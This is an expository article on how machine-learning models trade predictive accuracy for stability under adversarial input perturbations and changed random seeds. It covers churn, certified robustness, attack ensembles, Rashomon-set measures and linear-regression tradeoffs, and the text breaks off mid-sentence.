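# Giving up predictive fit for stability under altered inputs and changed starting values

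## What fit, perturbation and starting value mean

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples so that it can predict the answers for unlabelled cases. People usually judge these models by predictive fit, which is how well a model predicts unseen data from the same source as the data it was fitted to. A model with good predictive fit can still be unstable in two ways. A slight change to an input can change its prediction, and refitting to the same data from different starting values can produce a model that makes a different prediction for the same input. Engineers can reduce both kinds of instability, but they often lose some predictive fit. This loss is very consistent when they protect against altered inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 186 image classifiers built to withstand alterations, and none matched the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images.

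Both instabilities occur in ResNet-18, a neural network that sorts images into categories. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights. Researchers often train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (frogs, ships, trucks and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Standard training minimises error on unaltered training images. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way labels 94.87 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. It also reports a robust accuracy of 0.0 percent. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the network labels correctly after someone alters each one in the most damaging way they can find within a fixed perturbation budget. The budget, written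 epsilon, is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of size. A common budget for CIFAR-10 lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a person can still recognise the altered photograph.

The other failure can occur even when the inputs are unaltered. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting value, the set of weights from which training begins. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was only 0.15 percentage points, yet pairs of networks gave different predictions for an average of about 4.7 percent of the test images, or some 470 images.

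### What a test score averages over

Developers normally divide their data at random into three separate parts. They fit models to the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the size of each training step, and keep the test data out of the whole process until the end. The error on the test data then estimates how often the model will be wrong on new cases, provided, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, stress, that the new cases have a similar distribution to the old ones. For a classifier the calculation is simple:

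test error of h = (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here h is the fitted model, xᵢ is one of n test inputs, yᵢ is its correct label, and the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The sum covers only h's predictions on unaltered inputs from one source of data, so it leaves out h's predictions on altered inputs and all predictions by another model, h′, produced by refitting.

A high test score therefore doesn't guarantee any accuracy on altered inputs. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers under attack, lists a network larger than ResNet-18 with the same weakness. With standard training, it has 94.78 percent clean accuracy and 0.0 percent robust accuracy.

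The score is a slightly better guide to the effect of refitting, because it limits churn, the share of cases on which two fitted models give different predictions. Two models can only disagree about an input if at least one of them is wrong about it, so two models with 5 percent error each can disagree on at most 10 percent of the test set. Jiang and colleagues proved that the expected disagreement between two training runs equals the error rate if, whenever a given fraction of runs assign some label to an image, the label is right for that same fraction of such images. Jordan (2023) gives a short proof in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. The smaller ResNet-14 that Summers and Dinneen trained comes close to this equality, with about 10 percent error and 10.7 percent disagreement.

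So the score carries some information about how many predictions will change, but none about which ones. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices (usually the starting value and the order of the data). Average accuracy was 94.42 percent, but the network classified test image 776 correctly in only 36.2 percent of the runs and image 796 in 60.7 percent. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports churn among correctly classified images too, though at a lower rate than among misclassified ones.

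### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

In ordinary speech a coffee machine is simply robust, full stop. Freiesleben and Grote think this way of talking is of little use for machine learning, where researchers apply the word to quite different things, and they propose a definition with several places to fill in. Something (the target) is robust to something else (the modifier) if interventions on the modifier, within a stated range (the domain), do not change the target by more than a stated amount (the tolerance). In symbols, T is robust to M if

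d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m) comes from the literature on causation and means that someone sets M to the value m, as opposed to merely observing that value. Nobody has to carry out the intervention. It is enough that the target would stay put if they did. The modifier must come before the target in the process of building and using the model, since otherwise intervening on it could have no effect.

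For the altered photograph, the target is the label that a trained network assigns to it, and the modifier is its pixel values. The domain contains every version of the photograph within the perturbation budget. If d is 0 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ, and the tolerance is 0, the network is robust on that photograph only if no permitted alteration changes the label. ResNet-18 fails this test for almost every photograph that it labels correctly.

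With refitting, the target is the label that the newly trained network gives an unaltered photograph. The modifier is the starting value, and the domain could be all the starting values the program could draw, or only those that differ from a given one in a single digit. The training images, their order and the test photograph stay fixed. With a tolerance of 0, the label is unstable for at least 4.7 percent of photographs, the share on which an average pair of runs disagree, and for more when all the runs are compared. If the target is instead overall accuracy, with a tolerance of one percentage point, almost every run passes because accuracy varies so little. The modifier and the domain are the same in both cases but the verdict is the opposite, so asking whether training is stable is useful only after specifying the target.

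Because the condition must hold "for every m in D", a single bad case in the domain breaks robustness, however unlikely it is. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and use it to separate robustness from the measurement of uncertainty, in which likely scenarios count for more than unlikely ones. The strict reading is natural for altered inputs, because an adversary will look for the bad case. It usually seems too strict for starting values, since the program draws one more or less blindly. Williams and Schuler (2026) therefore relax it in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*. They count a fitting procedure as stable if two fits to the same data with different seeds rarely give predictions further apart than a chosen amount. Results for altered inputs are thus often worst cases, while those for starting values are often averages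 or probabilities, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

How large a tolerance to allow depends on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Similarly, in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022) treat sensitivity as a quantity that an analyst measures and robustness as a judgement that the measured change is too small to affect a decision.

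Stability in this sense is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A program that labels every photograph "frog" is robust to altered pixels and to every starting value, but it is only 10 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that predictive fit is necessary for a robustness analysis to be worth doing, though not sufficient for robustness.

### The training sample

Researchers also vary the training sample, the particular set of examples that the developers happened to collect. It is easy to confuse with the starting value because changing either one means refitting the model. Learning theorists have long used "stability" to mean insensitivity to the training sample. A learning procedure is stable in this sense if the fitted model barely changes when someone removes or replaces one training example, such as one of a thousand handwritten letters. Williams and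 Schuler model their definition on this one but vary the seed instead of the data.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), a study of models that estimate patients' risk, tests the effects of altered training data and changed seeds separately. In one set of runs the researchers refitted each model to resampled training data, and in another they changed only the seed. They did this with 500 and with 5,000 training cases, on simulated patients and on a clinical data set. Neural networks gave consistently more scattered predictions than logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics into a probability. Under resampling, the scatter shrank as the training set grew.

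If a patient's estimated risk changes when other patients enter the sample, there is little evidence about people like her, and collecting more should help. A change caused by the seed alone has nothing to do with the patients, because the data are the same. A study that resamples the data and varies the seed at the same time measures the two effects together.

These properties are easiest to tell apart in a linear model, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the inputs. When Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight of such a model by the smallest possible amount, no test prediction changed, because the fitting problem has one best value and the procedure reaches it from either starting value. Refitting the same model to different photographs will still change it. The model may also be vulnerable to altered inputs, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if an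 adversary slightly changes each one in the direction that lowers the right label's score, the effects on that score add up.

### Where each one enters an analysis

Broderick and colleagues divide a data analysis into four steps, each of which can fail while the others succeed. The analyst gathers data to stand in for some real-world goal, states a mathematical problem about those data, picks an algorithm to solve the problem, and runs the algorithm as code. One of their cases is a study of whether microcredit (small loans in developing countries) helps borrowers, using data from seven trials in seven countries. The mathematical problem was to estimate average effects, and their variation, in a linear model that pools information across countries. The algorithm approximated the answer by drawing many random samples, and the code was Stan, a standard statistical package. The study could be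 untrustworthy because the next country is unlike the seven, because a positive average hides that only a few borrowers gained, because the sampling stopped too far from the true answer, or because the code had a bug.

Altered inputs belong at the start of this sequence. Broderick and colleagues discuss adversarial examples under the heading of future goals, which concern whether results from the training data carry over to the cases the model is later used on. One can also fault the mathematical problem, since standard training minimises error only on unaltered images. Better optimisation would not fix this, because even an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly, in faultless code, could produce a network that mislabels the altered frog.

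Starting values belong to the algorithm, not to the data or the mathematical problem. They are needed only because the problem has to be solved with an approximation algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that seeks an approximate solution. Examples include gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error; k-means, which sorts data points into clusters by moving the cluster centres; and variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability distribution with the nearest member of a simpler family. (Theoretical computer scientists often reserve the term "approximation algorithm" for procedures whose result provably lies within some ratio of the best one, but here it implies no such guarantee.) If the procedure always arrived at a single best solution, the starting value would not affect the result.

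The steps overlap somewhat. An analyst who chooses a linear model when stating the mathematical problem removes the sensitivity to starting values at a later step. A discrepancy can also enter with the code and grow during training. Summers and Dinneen tested cuDNN, a library of low-level routines used by neural network software. By default, cuDNN does its arithmetic in a slightly variable way to run faster. The variation in a single operation was only 0.003 percent in one test, but with everything else held fixed, it produced ResNet-14 networks that disagreed on 10.5 percent of test images, compared with 10.7 percent when the starting values were freshly drawn.

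### Repeatable and insensitive

A common response is to fix the random seed. This makes a result repeatable, meaning that anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same numbers. Broderick and colleagues, following the American National Academies, call this reproducibility and keep "replicable" for an analysis that gives similar results on fresh data. Repeatability is worth having, and many published analyses lack it. With cuDNN, fixing the seed is not enough, because no seed controls its variation. Users can only switch the variation off, which makes training roughly 15 percent slower.

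A repeatable result may still be just as sensitive to its starting value. Summers and Dinneen trained a ResNet-14 with every source of chance controlled, so the run was exactly repeatable, and got 90.0 percent accuracy. Then they changed one weight in the starting value by one unit in its last binary digit, a change on the order of 0.0000000005, and trained again with everything else the same. The new network scored 90.12 percent. Across many such runs, each with a different weight changed, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images, almost exactly as much as networks with entirely different starting values. They could attribute the disagreement to a change in one digit only because they had first made training repeatable.

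Williams and Schuler describe what can go wrong when people mistake one property for the other. A statistician in a drug trial has specified in advance a machine learning method for adjusting the results, and the drug shows no effect. Knowing that the method depends on the seed, the statistician sets a new one, reruns the analysis, finds a significant effect and submits that result. The submission is repeatable, so a reviewer who runs the code will confirm every figure. Under the definition above, the statistician has behaved like an adversary, searching the domain of seeds for a value that moves the target. Requiring the seed to be chosen before the trial would prevent this search, but the estimate would be just as sensitive to the seed, because a different one might have led to a different conclusion about the drug.

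## How sensitivity is measured

Researchers measure a model's sensitivity by changing the input or the starting value and comparing the predictions before and after. They then reduce thousands of comparisons to one number, and a model can look stable by one such number and very unstable by another. For altered inputs, some measures report the effect of the most damaging change within a set limit, while others report the effect of a typical change. For starting values, some measures compare the overall scores of the refitted models, while others compare their predictions case by case.

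### Attacks

Robust accuracy belongs to the worst-case family. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write it as a probability:

Acc(f, ε) = P[ f(X) = Y, and f(X′) = f(X) for every X′ within ε of X ]

Here f is the classifier, X is a random test input and Y is its correct label. At ε = 0 this is clean accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows. The budget also depends on how distance is measured. The budget of 8 steps out of 255 uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The other common choice, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets an adversary make large changes to a few values. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

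Nobody can try every permitted version of a photograph, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong. The most popular attack is projected gradient descent. It computes the direction in which a small change to the image raises the classifier's error fastest, takes a step that way, moves back to the nearest permitted image if the step exceeded the budget, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the classifier isn't robust on that image, but a failed one may mean only that the search was poor. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

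Accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst input changes, and the bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30 percent clean accuracy. One gradient attack lowered its accuracy only to 79.67 percent, but another lowered it to 41.16 percent. The first attack followed the gradient of the usual training error, but the network's scores were so large that the probability of its predicted label was almost exactly 1. Nearly all of the gradient then rounded to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough to make a gradient attack work.

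Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such accidents. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best image so far. One raises the usual training error. The other works on a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if someone multiplies all the scores by a constant.
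- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the helpful ones, without using gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. A single attack can overstate robustness. On a network with 79.28 percent accuracy on unaltered images, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44 percent. The four together cut it to 18.50 percent because they succeeded on partly different images.

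Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8, and one classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero. Many of the published figures were thus too high because the original attacks were weak. AutoAttack is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but it also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists a "best known" accuracy next to each AutoAttack result.

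### Certified radii

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. For some classifiers, one can compute a certified radius at each input, a distance within which no alteration can change the predicted label. Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It can't exceed robust accuracy, but it may be much lower, because the certified radius may be smaller than the true distance to the nearest alteration that changes the label.

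Exact methods would close this gap by deciding, for each input, whether a damaging alteration exists. But for common networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Most certificates are therefore conservative. They either guarantee that the label is stable or give no answer, and they give no answer for some inputs whose label is stable.

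Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyse, is conservative in this way. It takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. This vote is itself a new classifier. If the winning label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below R can change the result of the vote, where

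R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 percent to 10 percent, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The guarantee holds because altering the image slightly only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift, and even that one keeps its majority up to R.

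The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier. Its radius also depends on the number of noisy copies, because the computer estimates p₁ from them. Suppose every copy gets the same label and the analyst wants 99.9 percent confidence. With 100 copies, the analyst can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With the same image and classifier, 100,000 copies give a radius of about 3.8σ.

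The budget matters even more. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained certified accuracies of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0, 19 percent at 2.0 and 12 percent at 3.0, even though they chose the best noise level for each radius.

When researchers have both a certificate and a strong attack, they can bound robust accuracy from both sides. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier whose developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32 percent. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 percent, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The developers' own attack had given an upper bound of 96.38 percent.

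Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong. A program that labels every photograph "frog" has an infinite certified radius everywhere. Robust and certified accuracy count only correct labels, so the program gets credit only for photographs of frogs.

### The local Lipschitz constant

A certificate can also come from a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Its scores F have Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

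‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The Lipschitz constant L must describe the scores, because the label jumps at a boundary. If the top score exceeds the next by a margin M and distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm, no alteration to the input smaller than M/(√2 × L) can change the label. For example, a margin of 2 and a constant of 4 give a certified radius of about 0.35.

A global constant must hold for all inputs, including ones the network will never receive. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives an upper bound with little computation, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes this bound as typically loose, and a loose bound on L gives a needlessly small radius. The local constant, which *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) defines over a ball around one input, is more informative. For the function x² and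 a ball of radius 0.1, the local constant is 0.2 around x = 0 and 6.2 around x = 3, but no finite global constant exists.

Local constants are also hard to compute. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reports exact values only for small networks. For larger ones, some methods sample the steepness of the scores at random points in the ball. These estimates cannot certify a radius, because the sample may miss the steepest point, making the constant too small and the radius too large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) instead computes guaranteed upper bounds that tighten as the ball shrinks.

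A small constant does not guarantee stable labels. If a developer divides all of a network's scores by ten, the constant and every margin become ten times smaller, so the same alterations still change the same labels. Comparing two networks by their constants alone is therefore misleading unless their margins are similar.

### Average change under random noise

Outside an attack, the worst alteration within the budget may never occur. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial alterations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. The linear model with 3,072 colour values shows how much the worst and typical changes can differ. If all the weights are equal and every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 3,072 times ε times the weight. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical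 change is √3,072, or about 55, times ε times the weight. The worst change is therefore about 55 times the typical one under the same budget. Someone worried about noisy sensors or rounded figures, rather than an adversary, has good reason to measure the average size of the change.

Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, do this for the kind of data that banks use. They alter each case K times at random. For case i they compute the volatility

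vᵢ = √[ (1/K) × Σ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ]

where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for the original case and ŷᵢₖ its prediction for the k-th altered version. The overall measure is the average of vᵢ over all cases. Their budget is a percentage of each variable's standard deviation, and the noise preserves the correlations in the data, so that two variables that normally rise together also do so in the altered cases. Because the formula compares predictions with each other and not with the true outcome, it separates instability from error.

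The test used records of credit card customers in Taiwan and three models that predict who will default. The table gives results for a 5 percent perturbation budget on the numeric variables. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter.

| Model | Test AUC | Volatility, uniform noise | Volatility, less noise where data are dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
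| Boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

The linear model had the worst fit and was the most stable. But the figures fall to less than a third when the noise is adapted to the density of the data, even though the nominal budget is 5 percent in both columns. The ranking also depends on which variables are altered. When Prakash and colleagues altered only the categorical variables (sex, education and marital status), the boosted trees were the most stable and the neural network the least, because the network relied more heavily on those variables.

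They advise keeping the budget small, because a good model's predictions should change when a customer's circumstances change substantially. A model whose predictions barely change under large alterations may be underfitted. Even with a small budget, high volatility can reflect a real threshold in the data. The measure has no natural maximum, so they recommend using it to compare models rather than to pass or fail a single one.

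An average can also hide a rare large shift. Suppose that 99 of 100 alterations leave a customer's predicted risk unchanged and one moves it by 50 percentage points. The volatility is 5 points, the same as for a customer whose risk moves by 5 points every time, though only the first customer is likely to get a different decision because of one unlucky error in the records. Prakash and colleagues mention the largest change among the K alterations as an alternative summary. It would distinguish these two customers, but it depends on K, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme case.

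In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure how much error noisy inputs cause. They add Gaussian noise to each numeric input of a network, with a standard deviation σ times the input's own, and compute the mean squared error against the true answers. They repeat this with fresh noise and find θ, the smallest error level that at least 95 percent of draws do not exceed. A robustness curve then plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ. An S-shaped function closely fits the curves for their five data sets, which rise slowly at first, then steeply, and level off where noise has swamped the signal.

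With noise on every pixel, θ for a digit classifier reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15. When each pixel had only a one-in-four chance of receiving noise, it reached that level at σ = 0.46. A heart disease model never reached twice its original error, even at σ = 1. This overstates its robustness, because its noise-free error was already 0.106 on a scale where 1 is as wrong as possible, compared with 0.014 for the digit classifier. An increase of 0.014 doubles the digit classifier's error but raises the heart disease model's by only 13 percent. Levene and Harris say that robustness is uninformative when a model's baseline performance is inadequate. A constant prediction, for example, gives a perfectly flat curve and has zero volatility on the measure of Prakash and colleagues.

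Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index from 0 to 1, but their method seems flawed. The index rescales every curve to the same height before comparing them, so it doesn't measure how large the errors become. A network that predicts yearly cancer deaths ranks first with 0.99, while the heart disease model scores 0.28. But the cancer network's θ doubled at σ = 0.05 and had reached 17.6 times the original error by σ = 0.41.

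### Accuracy across runs and churn

The simplest measure of sensitivity to starting values is the standard deviation of test accuracy across R refits of the model, each from different starting values. This estimate is uncertain when R is small. If accuracies follow a bell curve, its standard error is about 35 percent of its value with 5 runs and 7 percent with 100. The standard deviation shows how much the overall test score varies with the starting values, but it doesn't measure how much individual predictions change.

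Equal accuracy is very weak evidence that two classifiers agree. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 cases, so the spread of accuracy is zero. If they are wrong on the same 10 cases, they agree on all 100, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If they share no errors, they disagree on 20 cases, and if they share s errors, they disagree on 20 − 2s. Classifiers with independent errors would share about one and disagree on about 18.

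Churn, the share of cases on which two fitted models' predictions differ, measures the disagreement directly. With more than two runs, researchers usually average churn over pairs of runs. This average doesn't show whether the same few cases flip often or many cases flip occasionally. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) instead computes, for each case, the share of good models whose prediction differs from the best model's.

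Churn also does not count changes in probability that leave the label the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate the same case's risk at 9.3 percent and 40.0 percent. That difference would matter to a doctor or lender who uses the probability itself. One remedy is to count two risk estimates as conflicting when they differ by more than a set amount. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead average the absolute difference between two models' probabilities.

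### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Churn covers only models that someone has actually fitted. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, ask how much predictions could differ among all models that are nearly as good as a reference model h₀. These models form the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If err(h) is the share of cases that h gets wrong and γ is the chosen error margin, the set contains every model h of a given class, such as all linear classifiers, with err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + γ. Marx and colleagues define two measures on it:

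- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with h₀.

Discrepancy measures how many predictions could change if a developer replaced one model with another, while ambiguity counts everyone whose prediction depends on the developer's choice. Suppose there are 100 points in four groups of 25, and no linear classifier can get more than three groups right. Four classifiers do this equally well, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. But the four classifiers don't all agree on any point, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

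Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most 2 × err(h₀) + γ. For the two classifiers that are right on 90 of 100 cases, γ is 0 and the limit is the 20 disagreements already found. For less accurate models, the limit can be far above the actual discrepancy. On records used to predict rearrest, the best linear classifier was wrong 32.7 percent of the time. With a margin γ of one percentage point, the limit is 66.4 percent, but the actual discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity was 44 percent.

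To obtain these figures, they had to search the whole set. To measure ambiguity, they used an optimisation program to find, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person a different prediction from h₀. If its error was within the margin, they counted the person as ambiguous. For comparison, they also fitted 1,100 linear models in the ordinary way, with varying penalties on the weights, and counted conflicts among the good ones. This gave an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. An ordinary collection of models can therefore reveal disagreement but can't rule it out, just as a failed attack can't show that a model is robust.

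None of this disagreement came from starting values. Marx and colleagues used a classifier with provably the lowest training error as h₀, and the conflicts arose because other classifiers did almost as well. A linear model whose fitting problem has one best solution can have zero churn across starting values and still have high ambiguity. Two neural networks trained from different starting values may both belong to a Rashomon set, but the set also contains many networks that training would never produce. High ambiguity shows that the data allow conflicting predictions, but only repeated runs can show whether refitting produces them.

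The error margin directly affects the result because widening it can only add models to the set. Cavus keeps every model whose AUC is within 5 percent of the best. On one credit data set the best AUC was 0.995, so models down to about 0.945 qualified, which included every model he had trained. Few developers would regard those two scores as equally good. Marx and colleagues suggest a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, and they plot both measures for all margins so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

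Adding runs makes an estimate of average churn more precise without pushing it up or down, but it can raise and never lower the count of cases whose prediction changes in at least one run. If 2 percent of refitted models disagree with the original on a case, the chance of finding at least one disagreement is 18 percent with 10 refits and 87 percent with 100. A researcher who does only a few runs will therefore report fewer unstable cases, even if the training procedure is exactly the same.

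## What proofs show about altered inputs

Researchers have proved that protecting a model against altered inputs must reduce predictive fit under some assumptions and need not under others. These assumptions differ in the data, the amount of data or the kind of model. Many of the proofs use the same arithmetic about weights, which a linear model with two inputs is enough to explain.

### Large weights that cancel

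Suppose two thermometers sit one centimetre apart on a metal bar, and we want to predict the temperature at a point nine centimetres beyond the nearer one. If the temperature changes evenly along the bar, the exact answer is 10x₁ − 9x₂, where x₁ is the nearer thermometer's reading and x₂ is the other's. A cruder model averages the readings, predicting 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both models' weights add up to 1, so their predictions agree when the readings are equal. When the readings differ by 0.1 degrees, the crude model is wrong by 0.95 degrees. If that difference is typical, the crude model's mean squared error is about 0.90, while the exact model's is zero.

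Now add independent random noise with variance s² to each reading. The noise moves the prediction by w₁ times the first misreading plus w₂ times the second. These movements average zero and are unrelated to the model's original error, so only their variance matters:

added squared error = s² × (w₁² + w₂²)

With s² = 0.01, a typical misreading of 0.1 degrees, this adds 1.81 to the exact model's error and 0.005 to the crude model's. The totals are 1.81 and about 0.91, so the crude model, which fits clean readings worse, has about half the error on noisy ones. The exact model is still better if the noise variance is below about 0.005.

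An adversary who can shift each reading by up to ε would raise x₁ and lower x₂ so that both shifts push the prediction in the same direction, moving it by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|). With ε = 0.1, the prediction moves by 1.9 degrees in the exact model and 0.1 degrees in the crude one. The effect of random noise depends on the squared weights, while the effect of a worst-case shift depends on the absolute weights, which is why the worst change was about 55 times the typical one in the linear model with 3,072 colour values.

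A developer who expects noise can allow for it by choosing weights that keep both the clean error and the squared weights small. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ × Σ wⱼ²

where the first sum runs over the training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding fresh noise to n training examples and fitting the model to the result has the same effect on average, with λ = n × s². The penalty can only raise the error on the training data, but it may lower the error on test data if the unpenalised fit has picked up accidents of a small sample.

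Adversarial training of a linear model also penalises large absolute weights, because the worst shift turns each squared error into (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε × Σ|wⱼ|)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) compares adversarial training with the square-root lasso, an established statistical method that also penalises absolute weights. For both methods, one can choose the strength of the penalty and prove a limit on the error without knowing how noisy the outcomes are.

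### The exact price in linear regression

How much fit must a linear regression give up? Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the answer for one kind of data. The inputs are independent and follow bell curves with variance 1, and the outcome is θ₀·x plus random noise with variance σ². The adversary may move the inputs by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. For any fitted weights θ, the expected squared error on unaltered inputs is

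R = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

and the expected squared error after the worst alteration is

R + ε²‖θ‖² + 2 × √(2/π) × ε‖θ‖ × √R

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The worst alteration moves the prediction by ε‖θ‖, always in the direction that makes the existing error larger. The second term is the square of that movement, and the third appears because the movement adds to an error that is already there.

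The true weights θ₀ give the lowest error on unaltered inputs, but smaller weights limit how much an adversary can change the predictions by altering the inputs. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every best compromise is the true weights multiplied by a single number of at most 1. The table applies their formulas with σ² = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Share of each true weight kept | Error on unaltered inputs | Error after the worst alteration |
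|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the true weights give a slightly higher error than predicting zero every time. Shrinking each weight to 80 percent of its true value raises the clean error by only 4 percent and achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in error under attack. The error under attack is lowest at about 52 percent, and shrinking the weights further raises both errors.

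More data can't remove this tradeoff, because the table assumes that the developer already knows θ₀. But the result depends on the adversary changing only the recorded inputs, not the outcome. If someone really heated the metal bar, the target temperature would rise too, and the model with the true weights would correctly predict the rise.

### Many weak clues

In regression, any change in the prediction is a possible error, whereas a classifier's scores can change without affecting its answer as long as the same label stays on top. Even so, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task in which a model must lose accuracy to become robust to altered inputs.

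The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d inputs are each weakly predictive of the label, and are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1. If d = 100, η = 0.3 and p = 0.95, a single weak input has the same sign as the label only 62 percent of the time, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its mean of 0.3 × y. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

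Suppose an adversary can shift every input by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak input by 0.6 against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.3 × y to −0.3 × y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1 percent. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.6 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1.

Combining the inputs more cleverly doesn't help. The best possible classifier for unaltered inputs weighs x₁ and the weak inputs by how informative they are. It reaches 99.95 percent clean accuracy, and the same shifts reduce it to about 0.6 percent. Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every classifier, linear or not. If its clean error is at most δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

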